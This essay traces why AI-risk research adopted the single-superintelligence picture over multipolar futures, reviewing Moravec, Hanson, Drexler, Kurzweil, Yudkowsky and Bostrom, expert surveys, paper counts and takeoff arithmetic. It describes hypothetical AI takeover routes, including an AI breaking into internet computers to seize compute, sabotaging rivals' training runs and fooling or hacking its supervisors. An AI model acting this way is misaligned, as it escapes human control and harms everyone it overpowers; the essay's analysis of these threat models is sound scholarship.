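# Why the lone superintelligence became the standard picture of AI risk

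## The two pictures of the future and the question between them

AI risk is the danger that machines more capable than people will do humanity serious harm or take control away from it. Some writers who take this danger seriously picture a lone superintelligence, a single machine far better than any person at almost every mental task, which outgrows its rivals and then does whatever its goals require. Others picture what is usually called a multipolar future, in which power is spread among many AI systems, companies, states or computer copies of human minds, and none of them is dominant.

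Between 1986 and 2005, Eric Drexler, Hans Moravec, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil each published a detailed account of a world with machines smarter than people, and all four accounts included many actors. The field of AI risk took shape in the 2000s among people who knew these accounts, yet it settled on the lone superintelligence as its standard case. It so came to analyse AI risk as a problem that one superintelligent agent poses to humanity, a habit one can call the single-agent framing. The reason is not obvious, and there are several competing explanations.

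### Worlds with many minds

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his picture in *Mind Children* (1988). His article *After Life* (1989), drawn from the book, describes robots arriving as ordinary consumer goods. Many firms write their software, and a robot that learns too slowly loses its market to a faster one from another manufacturer. People then move their own minds into computers, where they can think faster, copy themselves and exchange memories. Because somebody else always has a better skill to offer, they keep exchanging until they remember mostly other people's lives and the boundary around a person means little. The speculation ends with a "supercivilization" that spreads outward from the sun, negotiates mergers with any others it meets, and may turn the whole universe into "an extended thinking entity". It is unclear how many minds hold power by then, but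 if there is only one, it formed by merger rather than conquest.

Biological humanity still does badly. In a passage of the book reproduced on the website organism.earth, the human race ends up "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec was fairly relaxed about this. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of the sequel, he describes the machines as humanity's children and thinks people should give them every advantage and then bow out.

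That sequel, *Robot* (1998), is more cleanly multipolar, at least on Earth. Moravec had already worked out its social arrangements in *The Age of Robots* (1993), which describes fully automated corporations that own property, sign contracts, compete for human customers and pay taxes that support a retired human race. A reviewer in *The Futurist* (1999) remarked that people would own these companies only nominally. Moravec also saw that an accident or a malicious person might produce a rogue corporation "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals", a problem that later writers would put at the centre of AI risk. He relied on the other corporations to contain it. Each would have built-in laws, including police clauses obliging the law-abiding to suppress an outlaw, by withholding services or by force, and anti-trust clauses making an overgrown corporation split into competitors. He gave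 the same answer in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions. The scheme rests on the large assumption that people can write laws into a superintelligence and adjust them until they work.

Even those restraints lapse away from Earth. Company divisions whose parent firms have failed, and people who have given up their legal humanity for a robot body, become what Moravec calls Exes, free to redesign themselves. They barter inventions, form joint ventures, merge, divide, and eat neighbours who fall behind. They are immortal and have long memories, so reputation matters a great deal and most have a motive to deal honestly. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) describes a later "bubble of Mind" that expands at nearly the speed of light and in which identities blur. He expects distance, incompatible ways of thinking and deliberate choice to preserve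 some boundaries even there, and competition to continue across them. The robots guarding Earth cannot stop the bubble, so in Moravec's account the presence of many rival superintelligences gives the people living among them no lasting protection.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is older than either book, and Moravec wrote about it for *Technology Review* in *Book Review* (1986). Drexler's main subject was nanotechnology, meaning molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including more of themselves. AI appears chiefly as automated engineering, which would design such machines far faster than human engineers could. States and alliances hold the power in this picture, and the machines are mostly their tools. These powers are rivals but cooperate where they can. Drexler hoped that democracies would develop the technology together and build defences against its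 abuse, but he also argued that the first power to develop it might overwhelm all the others, leaving only one.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil dated his Singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided people to follow, to 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In his picture, this intelligence belongs to nobody in particular. Tiny robots in the bloodstream connect brains to computers, and billions of people become partly and then mostly machine. Kurzweil's future is therefore mainly one in which people merge with their technology, in steps chosen through an open market. He thought the result would reflect human values because it would be made of humans. Like Moravec's picture, his becomes vague in the distant future, as intelligence spreads through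 matter until the universe, as he puts it, wakes up.

Hanson had done AI research for nine years by 1994 and later became an economist. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the possibility that designing intelligence from scratch is extremely hard. Engineers might still learn to model the small parts of a brain, such as synapses and cells, well enough to reproduce a particular person in a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how that person thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding the program. Hanson called the result an upload, and later an em, short for emulation. An upload can hold a job and can also copy itself. Most of the rest of the article follows from this ability to copy.

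His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered a loan to buy a brain and body for a copy of herself. She agrees if the copy could earn enough, after repaying the loan, to find its life worth living. Both lawyers can then take the same offer. If even a few uploads reason this way, copying continues until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any one capable upload will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that upload. Lenders speed this up, since the best credit risks are capable people with unusually flexible values. Over many rounds of copying, selection favours the values that earn a lineage the highest long-term return. Wages collapse while total wealth grows, and ordinary people who own shares in the lending firms could stop working and still get richer.

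Wages, debts and selection connect the billions of minds in this world, but those minds may not act independently. Hanson noted that if scanning a brain is very expensive, or if computers are very cheap by the time scanning becomes possible, copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might take almost every job. Some families of copies might also centralise their decisions about how many more to make. Whether such a world has billions of independent actors or a few dozen depends on how loyal copies are to one another. Hanson expected this loyalty to vary, with some families very close and others fighting constantly.

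He also considered a violent takeover and thought it unlikely. He pointed out that most societies contain groups that could seize power if they coordinated, yet short people do not massacre tall people, partly because nobody could be sure which group would be next and partly because the short and the tall live mixed together. Peoples who live apart go to war more often. He therefore wanted uploads to work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and a footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. The argument is good for groups of roughly comparable strength but weak when one party is stronger than all the others combined, as the single-agent framing assumes.

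*The Age of Em* (2016) expands the article into a book. Clans of copies, most descended from perhaps a thousand people or fewer, crowd into a few very dense cities, work for near-subsistence wages and double the size of the economy every month or so. Competition and trade still connect them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of the book quotes the economist Bryan Caplan as saying that his first reaction to Hanson's research is that it must be impossible, and that he then thinks about it for years.

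Moravec, Kurzweil, Drexler and Hanson all describe futures in which other powerful actors compete with a newcomer, police it, lend to it or absorb it during the period that decides how things turn out. This separates their futures from the lone superintelligence more clearly than the number of minds does. Moravec and Kurzweil imagined minds merging, Drexler allowed for a single winner, and Hanson's billions of minds may descend from a few dozen people.

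### The lone superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), gave the other picture its best-known form. It builds on the mathematician I. J. Good's suggestion in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In this picture, an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, and each improved version is better at making further improvements. The takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, is over in days or months, before anyone else can catch up. From then on nobody can correct or stop the system, and what happens to humanity depends on whatever goals it has. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton, and a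 superintelligence of this sort is one way such a world could arise.

Moravec's rogue corporation could be the same machine as Yudkowsky and Bostrom's lone superintelligence, since it also has superhuman intelligence and bad goals. But Moravec put it among peers with orders to restrain it, while in the Yudkowsky and Bostrom picture the peers have fallen too far behind to do so. Most of the practical disagreement follows from this difference. Work on law, trade, policing and the balance of power makes sense if there are peers who can restrain a rogue machine, but otherwise almost everything depends on building the one machine correctly.

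Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the two pictures in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, published. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway of self-improvement.) This rules out the simplest explanation for the single-agent framing, that its leading proponents didn't know about the alternative.

### Three things "single agent" can mean

The framing is hard to explain partly because the phrase "lone superintelligence" covers three separate claims. The first, "one winner", is about the outcome, and says that a single party ends up dominating the world. The second, "one mind", is about architecture, or how a system is put together. It says that the capable system is a unitary agent, with one set of goals and actions chosen to serve them, rather than a loose collection of programs or a group of agents with conflicting goals. The third, "one agent in the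 model", is about method. A researcher models a single decision-maker and treats everything else, including other decision-makers, as its environment.

Suppose AI systems take over the world's freight business, and a single company ends up with all of it. The company runs the business through thousands of separate programs that bid against one another for cargo, so an economist who studies it models it as an auction with thousands of bidders. One company has won the whole market, but no single mind runs it, and the economist's model does not treat it as a single agent.

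In another version, twelve companies survive, and each hands its whole business to one integrated AI system whose one goal is its owner's profit. Each company now has a single mind, but none has won, so an economist models the price war as a game with twelve players.

Suppose that twelve companies survive and each runs on a jumble of programs that nobody designed as a whole. An engineer wants to know how a carbon tax would change fuel use, so she models one company as a single decision-maker that minimises its costs, and treats its rivals' prices as fixed. Her model has only one agent, but she has not claimed that the company is one mind, let alone that it will outcompete the others.

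Conflating these claims is misleading because evidence for one is often no evidence for the next. A strong argument that takeoff will be fast supports the claim that there will be one winner, but leaves open whether that winner is a unitary agent or, as Drexler's later work would suggest, a large set of separate AI services with one owner. A theorem about an ideal single agent doesn't support the claim that there will be one winner or that the winner will be a unitary agent, because it assumes a single agent. The reasons people focus on one winner or one agent can also differ. Bostrom's reason for taking one winner seriously need not be why a graduate student, years later, wrote down a model with one agent.

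### Reasons, causes and how to test them

A reason for a view bears on whether it is true, while a cause of its spread is whatever led people to adopt it. Hanson's 1994 article shows both. His scenario depends on AI being very hard to design. His reason for expecting this is that the brain is among the most complex systems known, so progress in understanding intelligence may be slow. In a footnote he adds that this is his impression from nine years of AI research and that many AI researchers disagree. The nine years help to explain how he came to hold the view. Someone who had spent them in another laboratory might have formed a different view, but AI would have been just as hard to design.

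The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by its origin alone. If it turned out that the single-agent framing spread because a few early enthusiasts had money and a lively mailing list, a lone superintelligence would be no less likely than before. But such a finding can change how much weight to give to agreement. Agreement among a thousand researchers is some evidence for a conclusion if each of them weighed the arguments, but if they all picked it up from the same introductory reading, their agreement is hardly more evidence than the reading was. People also sometimes adopt a view because the argument for it is good, and then the argument is part of the explanation for the view's spread. Belief in a fast takeoff might have spread this way, and a historian who looked only for money and personalities would miss it.

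Plausible causes are easy to think up, so they need testing, and the simplest test is timing. A cause has to be at work before its effect, and if it grows or fades, the framing should do the same after some delay. For instance, Yudkowsky was defending the lone superintelligence picture before today's companies were selling large AI models, so those companies probably can't explain where the framing came from, though they may explain why it lasted.

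An explanation also has to account for who adopted the framing and who did not. If technical training inclines people to think about one machine at a time, roboticists and programmers should lean towards the lone superintelligence and economists away from it. Hanson, an economist, fits this pattern, but Moravec, who spent his career building individual robots, imagined a solar system full of competing ones. One exception does not refute a tendency, but several among the best-known figures would cast serious doubt on the explanation.

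The hardest test of a proposed cause is whether it favours the lone superintelligence over rival pictures. Faster computers, science fiction, rich donors with an interest in technology and the appeal of large stakes would have helped any dramatic story about the future of machines. These forces can explain why people began to worry about superintelligence at all, but not why the worry came to focus on a single machine, unless they would have done less for rival accounts such as Moravec's Exes devouring one another around the sun, or Hanson's lawyer and her million copies.

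## How far the single-agent picture prevailed

Most people who say that AI risk research assumed a lone superintelligence are relying on their impressions of the field. Measurements exist, but they start late. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) describes two large surveys from the 2010s, of 550 and 1,634 people. Both asked how likely AI was to end in catastrophe, not what form the catastrophe would take, so they cannot show how many experts had a lone superintelligence in mind around the time of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), when that picture was probably at its strongest.

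### What researchers thought likely

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked about the form of the catastrophe directly. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, mostly at specialist organisations such as MIRI, and 75 replied. They asked each respondent to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and to divide the probability among six possibilities:

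- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and does so.
- Influence-seeking AIs: training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and people lose control once these become capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
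- War: humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
- Misuse: one or more people or groups cause the catastrophe deliberately, with AI as their tool.
- Something else.

The lone superintelligence did not stand out. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. The means were higher, at 15–18% and 25%, partly because some respondents were very confident. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

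These averages are nearly even mainly because respondents disagreed, not because they had no opinion. An even split over six options would give each about 17%, which is almost exactly the mean for the named scenarios, but individual answers were far from even. For the lone superintelligence, about a quarter of respondents said 5% or less and about a quarter said 20% or more. Respondents did, however, have little confidence in their own answers (a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6).

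The "Superintelligence" option was also narrow because it combined a single system, hostile goals, a quick rise and complete domination. Anyone who expected one AI to win slowly had to assign that probability to another option. The alternatives weren't all multipolar either, since a war or an act of misuse could involve one AI or many. The answers show that by 2020 specialists gave the full Yudkowsky and Bostrom scenario less than a fifth of the probability on average, but not how many specialists expected a single winner of some kind.

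Clarke, Carlier and Schuett considered the disagreement among researchers their key result. They also noted that respondents thought the named scenarios about equally likely, even though the lone superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for the lone superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This is the most direct evidence of a retreat from that picture, but it relies on memory, and some respondents may simply have come to expect a different disaster to happen first.

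### Technical research

Most counts of research papers turn up very little work on multiple AIs. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the existing literature on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and used an algorithm to group it without preset topics. None of the five resulting clusters was about AI systems interacting with one another. Some papers may still have covered the subject, because this kind of algorithm can fold a small topic into a larger, related one.

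Counting how often writers used words such as "singleton" and "multipolar" each year would be a more direct measure. Kirchner and colleagues published word clouds for their clusters but no count of either word, and there seems to be no well-known count elsewhere.

In the early 2020s, the large AI companies were doing almost no work on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Delaney (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and found none specifically about it. DeepMind had published papers on multi-agent interaction in general, so at least one company had relevant expertise. Delaney did not expect the companies' incentive to do such work to grow much.

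The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how safety research deals with anti-Black racism that also classified the field's topics. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. The model identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and classified 19 of them (0.9%) under multi-agent safety.

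That is very few, but conference papers are a poor guide to what safety researchers worry about. The same classification has only 14 papers on scheming and deception by AI systems and two on control (getting useful work out of an AI that may be working against its operators), though both are major concerns at the leading safety organisations. Each paper also counts only once, under its main topic, and the ten conferences do not include AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. The true number of papers that discuss several AIs is probably well above 19, but it would have to be many times higher to reach even a tenth of the total.

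Three subjects dominate the rest of the list, making up 72% of it: interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Most of this work uses a single-agent framing in that it studies one model at a time, but it doesn't claim that one AI will win out. For example, a researcher can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb without assuming that the chatbot will take over the world.

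The subject closest to the lone superintelligence is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. It stayed roughly the same size between 2020 and 2025 while research on language models grew. In Silva and Oduro's figures, it accounted for about six of 34 safety papers in 2020 (17.6%) and about eight of 1,282 in 2025 (0.6%). Even in 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, so the theory of ideal agents was already a minority interest at these conferences.

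Much of the field's writing appears on forums, which conference counts miss but Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety covers. The 2025 edition has about 800 links and a new section, *Multi-agent first*, with 62 papers. Only 24 of these are in the two categories about aligning several AIs and predicting how they will behave together. Much of the rest concerns the many humans whose values an AI ought to respect. Work on several AIs therefore makes up roughly 3% of the review, or slightly less if some papers appear in both categories. The new section doesn't prove that a new field has emerged, because the reviewers also searched harder than in earlier years and reorganised their categories, according to the review's *Methodology*.

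The standard vocabulary has changed less than the list of topics. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of the same project, lists the field's traditional problems, such as an agent's reasons to resist being shut down. The reviewers matched each line of research to the problems it might help with. They matched the two categories of research on multiple AIs to goals that go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and to a superintelligence that can fool its human supervisors or hack its software supervisors. None of these problems is about what AIs might do to each other, so the list apparently had no good match for the main subject of this research.

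Interest has grown since Delaney's review. Specialists in *Expert Survey* (2025) rated 105 research areas on importance and how much progress seemed possible. All the multi-agent areas ranked in the top 30, with ways of evaluating multi-agent systems seventh and multi-agent security eighth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites recent work on multi-agent security. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how developers check that AI agents work properly, coded 262 papers, 47 of which are about multi-agent systems.

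That last figure, 18%, is twenty times Silva and Oduro's 0.9%, but the two aren't comparable because the review started from work on AI agents, not from AI safety as a whole. Most of the 47 papers rely on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing systems, and theoretical approaches ranked near the bottom of the expert survey. So the new interest is largely in testing systems of interacting agents, which is only distantly related to Hanson's economy of copied minds or Moravec's corporations policing one another.

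### Strategy and governance

Among people writing about strategy, the picture of a lone superintelligence was probably most influential between 2014, when *Superintelligence* appeared, and about 2017. The reading that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave their respondents for the other scenarios shows the start of its decline. They cited a 2016 piece by Holden Karnofsky for misuse and a 2018 piece by Allan Dafoe for war. The two scenarios about AIs seeking influence or chasing easy-to-measure goals came from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Meanwhile, critics such as Tom Adamczewski were examining how the arguments for worrying about AI had changed, and by 2021 Andrew Critch and Christiano had written new stories of failure.

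Strategists had already considered some other possibilities. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett named one scenario after the book because they thought it was the one most people remembered, but they admitted in a footnote that the name was probably a mistake, since Bostrom describes many scenarios. If they were right about what people remembered, the book's readers did some of the narrowing themselves.

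Worries about arms races are older still, as Drexler's from 1986 show, but they don't show that strategists expected power to stay divided. Writing of this kind does take rivals seriously, so critics are wrong to say that strategists never thought about competition. Yet the race in Drexler's account matters so much because the winner may end up ruling everyone. Such writing is compatible with the lone superintelligence, since many actors matter during the race but perhaps only one matters afterwards.

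More recent writing usually treats the lone superintelligence as one scenario among several. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists destructive competition among the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In that scenario, AI labour speeds up contests that leave everybody worse off, and no single system has to win. The best figures on how likely specialists consider each scenario still date from 2020, when specialists already rated the lone superintelligence level with its named rivals. It is harder to say how they would divide their probability in 2026.

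### Public debate

There is little evidence of how far the picture prevailed in public debate. *AI discourse analyzed* reports an AI-assisted study of essays and social media posts that identified five main areas of disagreement: the pace and nature of progress, the primary existential risk, the economic consequences, geopolitical strategy, and how hard alignment is. The list does not include whether the future holds one powerful AI or many. Perhaps most people agreed about it, or few had thought about it. It could also fall under another heading, since people who argue about the pace of progress are often arguing indirectly about whether anyone could gain a decisive lead.

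Stories with very few decisive actors still find a large audience. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, the future depends on two AI systems, one American and one Chinese, which strike a bargain. This is still far from a world of many firms and minds in which no one dominates. Public debate may never have followed the specialists in moving away from the lone superintelligence, but one popular scenario and a list of five disagreements are not enough to settle the matter.

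### Witnesses with a case to make

Several writers say that the single-agent framing dominates. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) says that most alignment research is about making one superintelligent system pursue goals compatible with human ones. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) says that academics have generally paid less attention to competition among several AIs. Arb Research describes traditional safety work as focused on individual agents and idealised decision theory.

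All three statements are testimony from people arguing for more attention to many AIs, who have a reason to present the subject as neglected. Wu's comes from a student dissertation with no count to support it, and Arb Research made its remark while summarising the case for multi-agent research. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also wanted more work on neglected scenarios, but they at least had figures showing that specialists did not think the lone superintelligence especially likely.

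The sources disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly talking about different things. The papers that Singer and Garzino Demo cite for the assumption of one central, potentially catastrophic agent include a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions. That paper deals with one model at a time, but it is not about a superintelligence taking over the world. If Singer and Garzino Demo mean that technical researchers usually study one system at a time, the paper counts support them up to the end of 2025, but their description was already out of date in 2020 if they mean that most specialists expect a lone superintelligence to take over.

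## Belief in a fast takeoff and a decisive lead

The simplest explanation for the single-agent framing is that people found the argument for it convincing. If one machine is going to improve itself faster than anyone else can follow, people who worry about AI should worry mostly about that machine, and the influence of donors or mailing lists isn't needed to explain why many of them did. But the argument took about fifty years to develop, and its older parts apply just as well to a world of many machines.

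### From Good to Bostrom

As early as 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control, according to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing wrote about machines in the plural and thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Irving John Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and gave the best-known version in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

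This passage leaves open how fast the explosion would be and where it would happen. It could happen across a thousand laboratories that sold each other their designs, which is roughly what Kurzweil's Singularity looks like.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described a different way for a small lead to become total victory. A factory that can build a copy of itself can double its output again and again, and it can make weapons as well as more factories. Drexler therefore feared that the first power to have such factories, which he called the "leading force", might end up as the only one. The leading force is a state or an alliance, so his argument that there could be a single winner does not depend on a superhuman agent.

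Yudkowsky added the claim that the single-agent framing most depends on, that the intelligence explosion would be local, happening inside one project. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) observed that, so far, whatever does the improving has stayed much the same while its products got better. Evolution produced better animals, which hardly ever improved evolution in turn. Human brains improved technology but are still much like the brains of the first farmers. An AI that rewrites its own code would be both the improver and the product. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A fixed investment pays the same amount each year (y = mt), but reinvested interest earns interest of its own (dy/dt = my), which gives exponential growth. An AI that also got better at finding improvements might grow faster still.

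He expected such a loop either to peter out or to explode. In related posts he borrowed the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the number of further fissions each fission causes. For an AI, k is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. The chain grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Smooth progress at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

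*Hard Takeoff* also describes jumps that need no self-improvement. Suppose an AI calculates that its planned changes will take fifty years, then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement will run on the extra hardware. Yudkowsky expected another jump once an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do.

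Readers objected in the comments that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow from fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that the human pace is a narrow band in a huge range of possible speeds, and that an AI would probably fall outside it and look either stuck or explosive. But, as a commenter named Phil replied, people will do the work of improving the early versions, and even a very intelligent AI would rely on them for a while to build its parts, which ties it to the human pace at least at the start.

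Yudkowsky had a separate argument for one mind that doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is. He noted that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not the same as one scientist who has read all of their papers and can connect them directly. He therefore expected a single large mind to beat a crowd of smaller ones. The argument would apply just as well to twelve large minds in twelve companies.

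Bostrom brought these ideas together in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* under the name decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He compared the likely length of takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects, which in past technology races was often a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up begins, whereas several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it lasts decades.

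### The 2008 debate

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about local takeoff in a long series of posts on the blog they shared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, says that thousands of readers followed the debate, and describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. The change would be gradual only in a relative sense, since Hanson expected an economy of uploads to grow fast, but he doubted that the growth would happen inside one project.

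Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses them to make further improvements, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from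 a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but drew a different lesson. The more of its research and supply chain a project contains, the more of its gains it can reinvest. If a firm produces 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, becoming 50% better at research speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart also couldn't improve the hardest part of the work, his engineers' thinking, whereas an AI could improve its own.

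Yudkowsky applied this idea to nanotechnology, and was willing to believe that the technology would not give anyone a sudden military advantage. If a hundred groups were racing to build self-replicating machines, a one-week lead might not be decisive, even though by one calculation some machines of this kind could spread across the Earth in two days. The winner would still have to design weapons, and self-replication comes in degrees. Factories might make 50% of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%, with rivals close behind at each stage and nuclear missiles to deter anyone tempted to strike.

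He thought uploads were more dangerous. If the first ones able to do research ran at 10,000 times human speed, a one-day lead would give them about 27 years of thinking time, which they could spend making themselves faster. This requires very fast computers to exist already when the first uploads arrive. He accepted that uploads that initially ran at a hundredth of human speed would give their owners no special advantage.

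Hanson suspected that futurists habitually imagine technologies as more self-sufficient than they turn out to be. His examples included space colonies, Drexler's factories and superintelligences. He argued that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade become even more capable because each can draw on advances made everywhere else.

Yudkowsky replied that AIs would find it hard to trade the things that mattered most. Two AIs that look at the same apple may store what they learn in different internal formats, so neither can directly copy the other's knowledge. An improvement to one AI's code would also be hard to sell to an AI with different code. He pointed out that AI programs in 2008 hardly ever imported learned knowledge from one another, and he expected gains to stay inside the AI that made them.

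Events since then have fit Hanson's view better on this point. Companies have built large language models on a shared, published design, and developers often train one model on another's output. Yudkowsky did better on a related prediction. He doubted that an AI could match humans at something like biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs, and the leading models are general. The implications are less clear for a period when AIs do nearly all the research, because a company could then keep its most valuable discoveries to itself.

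In *Total Tech Wars*, a post from late November, Hanson objected to how the forecast was framed as well as to the forecast itself. Every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war that one side must win. A powerful group that believes this will stop sharing and trading, its rivals may have to do the same, and they end up in a total war because they expected one. He granted that a group that suddenly found the last piece needed for brain emulation when computers were already cheap could become enormously rich and might turn its wealth into military power. But he wanted a reason to think this technology was different from other big ones.

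In his reply, Yudkowsky described three ways a technology might develop. If progress is smooth enough, nobody pulls far ahead even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steeper, secrecy lets the leader pull away and sharing prevents this, so expectations can fulfil themselves. He thought nanotechnology was probably like this. But if progress contains cliffs, one more discovery can give somebody the option of taking over the world no matter how much everyone has shared, and he thought AI was like this. (In the next post he also argued that a world with no central authority would be worse, which is a separate reason to care about a single winner.)

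Hanson and Yudkowsky never quite debated the same question. Hanson used "total war" for any contest with everything at stake, whether the winner shoots the losers or starves them. Yudkowsky took it to mean active hostility and objected that his project had not stabbed anyone. James Miller, who also wrote for the debate, suggested that Hanson was talking about the arrival of uploads and Yudkowsky about the time after an intelligence explosion, in which case both could be right.

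They also disagreed about evidence. Hanson wanted people to test their concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, and he trusted the concepts economists use to study growth. Yudkowsky replied that many different concepts fit the same history. He asked which of them, tested only on the world before humans, would have let anyone predict the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that there might not have been any.

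A more promising exchange ended early. Hanson asked whether the scenario with a one-day lead assumed that the leading team could double its production in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of production wasn't the point, since about a cubic metre of nanocomputers would be enough. But Hanson's comparison of the length of the lead with the doubling time is a good way to see when a lead becomes decisive.

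### What a head start is worth

Suppose a leader and a follower go through the same growth, with the follower L months behind. If capability doubles every d months, the leader's capability after t months is 2^(t/d) times the starting level, and the follower's is 2^((t−L)/d) times that level. The ratio between them is 2^(L/d), which does not depend on t, so the leader stays ahead by the same factor for as long as the growth lasts.

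A project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, and about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. Growth is exponential and the absolute gap keeps widening in both cases, but only the 64-fold advantage looks anything like domination.

Growth that is faster than exponential behaves differently. A simple example is dx/dt = kx², where k is now just a constant. Its solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which reaches infinity at a finite time T. The follower would get there at T + L, so the ratio between them is 1 + L/(T − t), and this rises without limit as T approaches. For a six-month lead, the cases compare as follows:

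| How capability grows | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
| --- | --- |
| By a fixed amount each month, from zero | 2 after one year, 1.1 after five years |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 throughout |
| Doubles every month | 64 throughout |
| dx/dt = kx² | 1.5 one year before T, 7 one month before, about 180 one day before |

Nothing physical reaches infinity, and Yudkowsky accepted that hardware sets limits. But if those limits are far above human level, a leader could get far ahead of everyone else well before reaching them. It's also unclear what it means for one mind to be 64 times as capable as another, so I read the table as showing how sensitive the conclusion is to the assumptions, not as a forecast.

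Even so, the arithmetic shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't imply one winner. The outcome depends on the growth law, on the doubling time if growth is exponential, and on whether the leader and follower grow separately. Hanson's economy of uploads doubles about every month, so a six-month lead would give a single firm a 64-fold advantage if it had all of that growth to itself. But in his picture the whole economy produces the doubling, and each firm buys most of what it needs from others. Copying also helps followers by shortening the lead.

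A leader also needs returns to self-improvement to hold up, because d gets longer if each doubling is harder than the last. And it has to turn its intelligence into power before the followers have gone through the same growth. Breaking into rivals' computers and sabotaging their training runs might be quick enough, if attack is easier than defence at that point. Winning elections or buying up the world's supply of chips would probably take years.

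The followers may also combine against the leader. If capabilities can be added together, two rivals roughly match a leader that is 1.4 times as capable as each of them, but it would take 64 to match a leader that is 64 times as capable. A close race with yearly doublings therefore favours a balance of power, provided the followers notice the threat and trust each other enough to act.

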